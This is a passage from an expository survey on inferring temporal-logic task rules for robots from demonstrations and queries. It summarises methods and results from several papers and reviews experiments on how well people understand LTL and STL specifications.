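The value of the situation before the choice is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. If θ = 3 and only one of the agent's two possible last actions satisfies the rule, the agent chooses that action with probability 95%. The program adjusts θ to match the demonstrator's success rate.

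A direct calculation has to consider every possible run. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's main test has four actions, two outcomes for most actions and a horizon of 10 steps, so there are about 8^10 runs, or a billion. Their method avoids most of this work by merging situations where the same choices have the same consequences and skipping choices that no longer matter. The resulting diagram had 577 nodes for the intended rule and at most 1,913 for any rule they tried. As the horizon grows, the diagram's size increases at most linearly and the total running time polynomially.

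The running time also depends on how much a program must remember to track the rule. Tracking a chain of ten subgoals takes only 11 states, one for each number of subgoals completed so far, while tracking a checklist of ten items that can be completed in any order takes 1,024, one for each possible set of completed items.

The test used a version of the earlier lava task in which the agent sometimes slips to the left. It included six unlabelled runs, and one failed because the agent kept slipping. The table shows the natural logarithm of each rule's likelihood relative to having no rule.

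| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 27 |
| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
| No rule | 0 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The intended rule is the longest and has the best score. Its likelihood is about 160,000 times that of the runner-up, even though one run violates it. "Avoid lava" is true of all five successful runs but predicts the behaviour worse than no rule, probably because an agent trying only to avoid lava would have stayed further away from it.

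The method can also learn from failed demonstrations. In another example, wind blew an agent off course as it tried to reach a tile while avoiding others. An earlier version of the method, which didn't model such accidents properly, ranked the intended rule last. The new version rated it more than three times as likely as any alternative.

These results show that the method can pick the right rule from eight hand-picked candidates, but not that it can find the rule among millions. Scoring a candidate took roughly 1.5 seconds, mostly to build its diagram. At that rate, scoring the 19 million formulas of size up to 9 over three propositions would take about 11 months, while a program that only checks whether they fit the traces needs a fraction of a second. The method reduces running time from exponential to polynomial in the horizon, but it doesn't reduce the number of candidate rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte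 and Seshia leave open how to choose the candidates and set their prior probabilities.

### Detours as evidence

A person who walks around the nursery when the direct route goes through it gives some evidence of a rule against entering. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use this kind of evidence in place of bad runs. They assume that the demonstrator keeps some quantity low, such as path length, while obeying the rule.

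If a demonstration is at most 1 + δ times as long as the shortest acceptable run, then any run shorter than the demonstration's length divided by 1 + δ must violate the rule. Suppose the person walks 14 metres around the nursery when the direct route is 10 metres. With δ = 0.2, every route shorter than about 11.7 metres must be unacceptable, including the direct one. With δ = 0.7, the limit falls to about 8.2 metres, so the direct route might be acceptable and the detour might be carelessness.

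The learner tries formulas that the demonstrations satisfy, from smallest to largest. For each one, it plans a run that satisfies the formula with a low objective value. If that value is below the limit, the formula is too permissive, and the learner adds the run to its sample as a bad example. Chou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this search returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. Assuming that the demonstrations are near-optimal therefore lets the learner generate the bad examples it lacks, but it still looks for the smallest formula.

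In one experiment, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order while avoiding two obstacles. After one demonstration, the learner missed the requirement to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the most efficient route passed them in that order anyway. It found the requirement after a second demonstration on another floor plan, where the robot had to double back. The learned formula has size 20 when written with the usual operators.

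The learner also recovered a rule of size 19 from two human demonstrations of a robot arm preparing a drink, recorded in virtual reality. It tried three formulas, taking 30 minutes each. Both demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task, but the learned rule did not include it because passing through carried no penalty.

Cost can therefore help this learner separate habits from requirements. Putting the fork down before the spoon probably adds no cost, so it would give the learner no grounds for inferring a rule. A habit that does add cost, such as always wiping the counter first, could still look like a requirement if δ is small.

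The method also has trouble with prohibitions that take the demonstrator no extra effort to obey. Breaking the cup would not save a person any effort, so an intact cup is no evidence of a rule against breaking it. Such a rule matters if the robot, unlike the demonstrator, could gain by violating it. For instance, the only charger might be in a nursery that the robot is not supposed to enter.

### Rules for longer tasks

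The table compares the largest rules in these experiments, not counting the air-combat exercises.

| Learner | What it prefers among rules that fit | Runs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | more conditions | 71 | 12 |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | better predictions of the demonstrator's actions | 6 | 3 |
| Chou and colleagues | smallest formula that rules out cheaper runs | 2 | 5 |

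The dinner-table task is the closest to a household chore. It involves eight pieces and a centrepiece, which is close to the average of 10.5 objects in the original BEHAVIOR activities, but some of those activities involve 34. With 34 subtasks, the tree prior would allow about 10^51 orders, so a learner that draws 10,000 samples would need very good guidance to find the right one.

Newer work has not clearly extended these results to much longer human tasks. The 2026 survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* still cites two papers by these same groups, from 2018 and 2022, as its examples of learning LTL from demonstrations. The recent tests by Fahim and colleagues did not use human demonstrations.

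*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) tested people on rules about where objects should go. It compared rules inferred from their demonstrations with rules they wrote in a formal language or in English. Inference from demonstrations was the most reliable. It recovered six of the 12 target formulas for every participant, and each of the others for at least 74% of participants. This suggests that people can convey some rules better by acting than by writing, though the study does not establish this for long sequences of actions.

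### Asking questions

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an informative run. The classic example is L*, which learns an automaton using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requests a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

L* finds the smallest automaton for the intended rule in polynomial time if a teacher answers both membership and equivalence queries, whereas finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed sample is NP-hard. Asking questions can therefore reduce the computation needed as well as the ambiguity, but someone has to answer them correctly.

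*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a reinforcement learning program as the teacher. The program answers a membership query by trying to produce the trace and observing the reward. To answer an equivalence query, it uses the proposed automaton to guide its actions and looks for rewards that contradict it. In simulated office and Minecraft tasks, this method found an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than three other methods, some of which never found one.

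This is a good solution in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. In a home, the robot might have to enter the nursery to discover that it shouldn't, and it may not get a reward signal to learn from. Roy's and Huang's tests both used a simulated user, so neither study shows how well people would answer.

Membership queries seem manageable because the person only has to say whether a run was acceptable. Equivalence queries are much harder because the person has to understand the proposed rule and think of runs on which it fails.

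### Short formulas and simple rules

Psychologists have found that people prefer short rules in some settings. In 2000, Jacob Feldman reported that a category is harder to learn when the shortest propositional formula for it is longer. In 2008, Noah Goodman and colleagues modelled this kind of learning as Bayesian inference with a prior that favours short rules.

These findings give some support to minimal size as an inductive bias, but they concern categories of objects defined by features such as shape and colour. They don't show that people find short LTL formulas simple, since LTL has operators that most people have never used. The earlier elevator requirement is one easy sentence in English but has size 41 in LTL. Conversely, F *red* → G *red* has size only 6, but it takes some thought to see that it requires a red light to be always on or never on.

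In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people with some training understand LTL. They ran written surveys with two classes, of 90 and 57 students, and with 29 researchers, then asked 11 more students to explain their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and most also judged whether traces satisfied formulas.

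Students and researchers made similar mistakes in all three tasks, and translating English into LTL caused the most errors. The project began after two of its researchers attended a talk about robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it.

Common errors included misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", and leaving out or adding the operators F and G. Suppose a learner returns *store* → *dry*, which applies only to the first step. Requiring a dry cup whenever the robot puts it away would take G(*store* → *dry*). A learner that is biased toward short formulas will return the version without G if both fit the sample, and a reader who mentally adds the G will think the rule is correct.

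Experts don't always use the same definitions either. In Shah and colleagues' paper, φ U ψ requires ψ to become true after the present step and φ to still be true at that step. Under this definition, the good run {wash}, {store} violates ¬*store* U *wash*, because the only washing happens at the first step. The difference hardly matters for the dinner table, where all the pieces start out of place, but a user reading a formula needs to know which definition applies.

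### Noticing a wrong rule

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested directly whether people can tell if a formal specification is good enough. They asked 62 adults to judge whether specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical conditions and time limits to the operators of LTL.

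Each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have been right about 50% of the time.

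Participants usually accepted valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. This is the most worrying kind of mistake, and it is the same kind a reader makes by accepting the formula A for the robot that must not get stuck. The formula permits some good runs, and to reject it the reader has to think of a bad run that it also permits.

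People were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they made these mistakes. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were also especially prone to overconfidence.

Neither the size of a specification nor the depth of its nesting had a significant effect on accuracy. The specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, so this is weak evidence against the idea that short formulas are easier, and the experiment cannot show whether people would do better with a formula of size 5. Translating the symbols into English or arranging the conditions as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy either.

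An ordinary user might do better in some ways, since LTL formulas contain no numerical limits and people know their own wishes better than the rules of a new game. But familiarity can also mislead people. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists reading specifications in Z, another formal language, tended to fall back on everyday reasoning instead of following the logic when a specification referred to real things. Someone who reads X(¬*nursery* U *store*) may similarly see a sensible rule about the nursery and assume it also applies after the cup has been put away.

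Claims that people can easily interpret logical formulas have rarely been based on experiments. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None of the papers had tested its claim by asking people other than its authors to interpret the formulas its method produced.

A learner could avoid much of this difficulty by showing people runs instead of formulas. For X(¬*nursery* U *store*), it could show the robot shelving a dirty cup and then entering the nursery. Most people would reject that run at once, without having to imagine it. Roy and Huang's learner already generates traces that satisfy one candidate rule but violate another, so it could supply such runs.

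Long tasks make this approach slower. With unrestricted traces, Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 labels on average. Watching 16 runs as long as the average demonstration in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge would take about an hour and a half. A person who looks away could also miss a brief visit to the nursery and give the wrong label. The learner could save time by showing only the steps where a relevant fact changes, but it would first have to identify which facts are relevant to the person.
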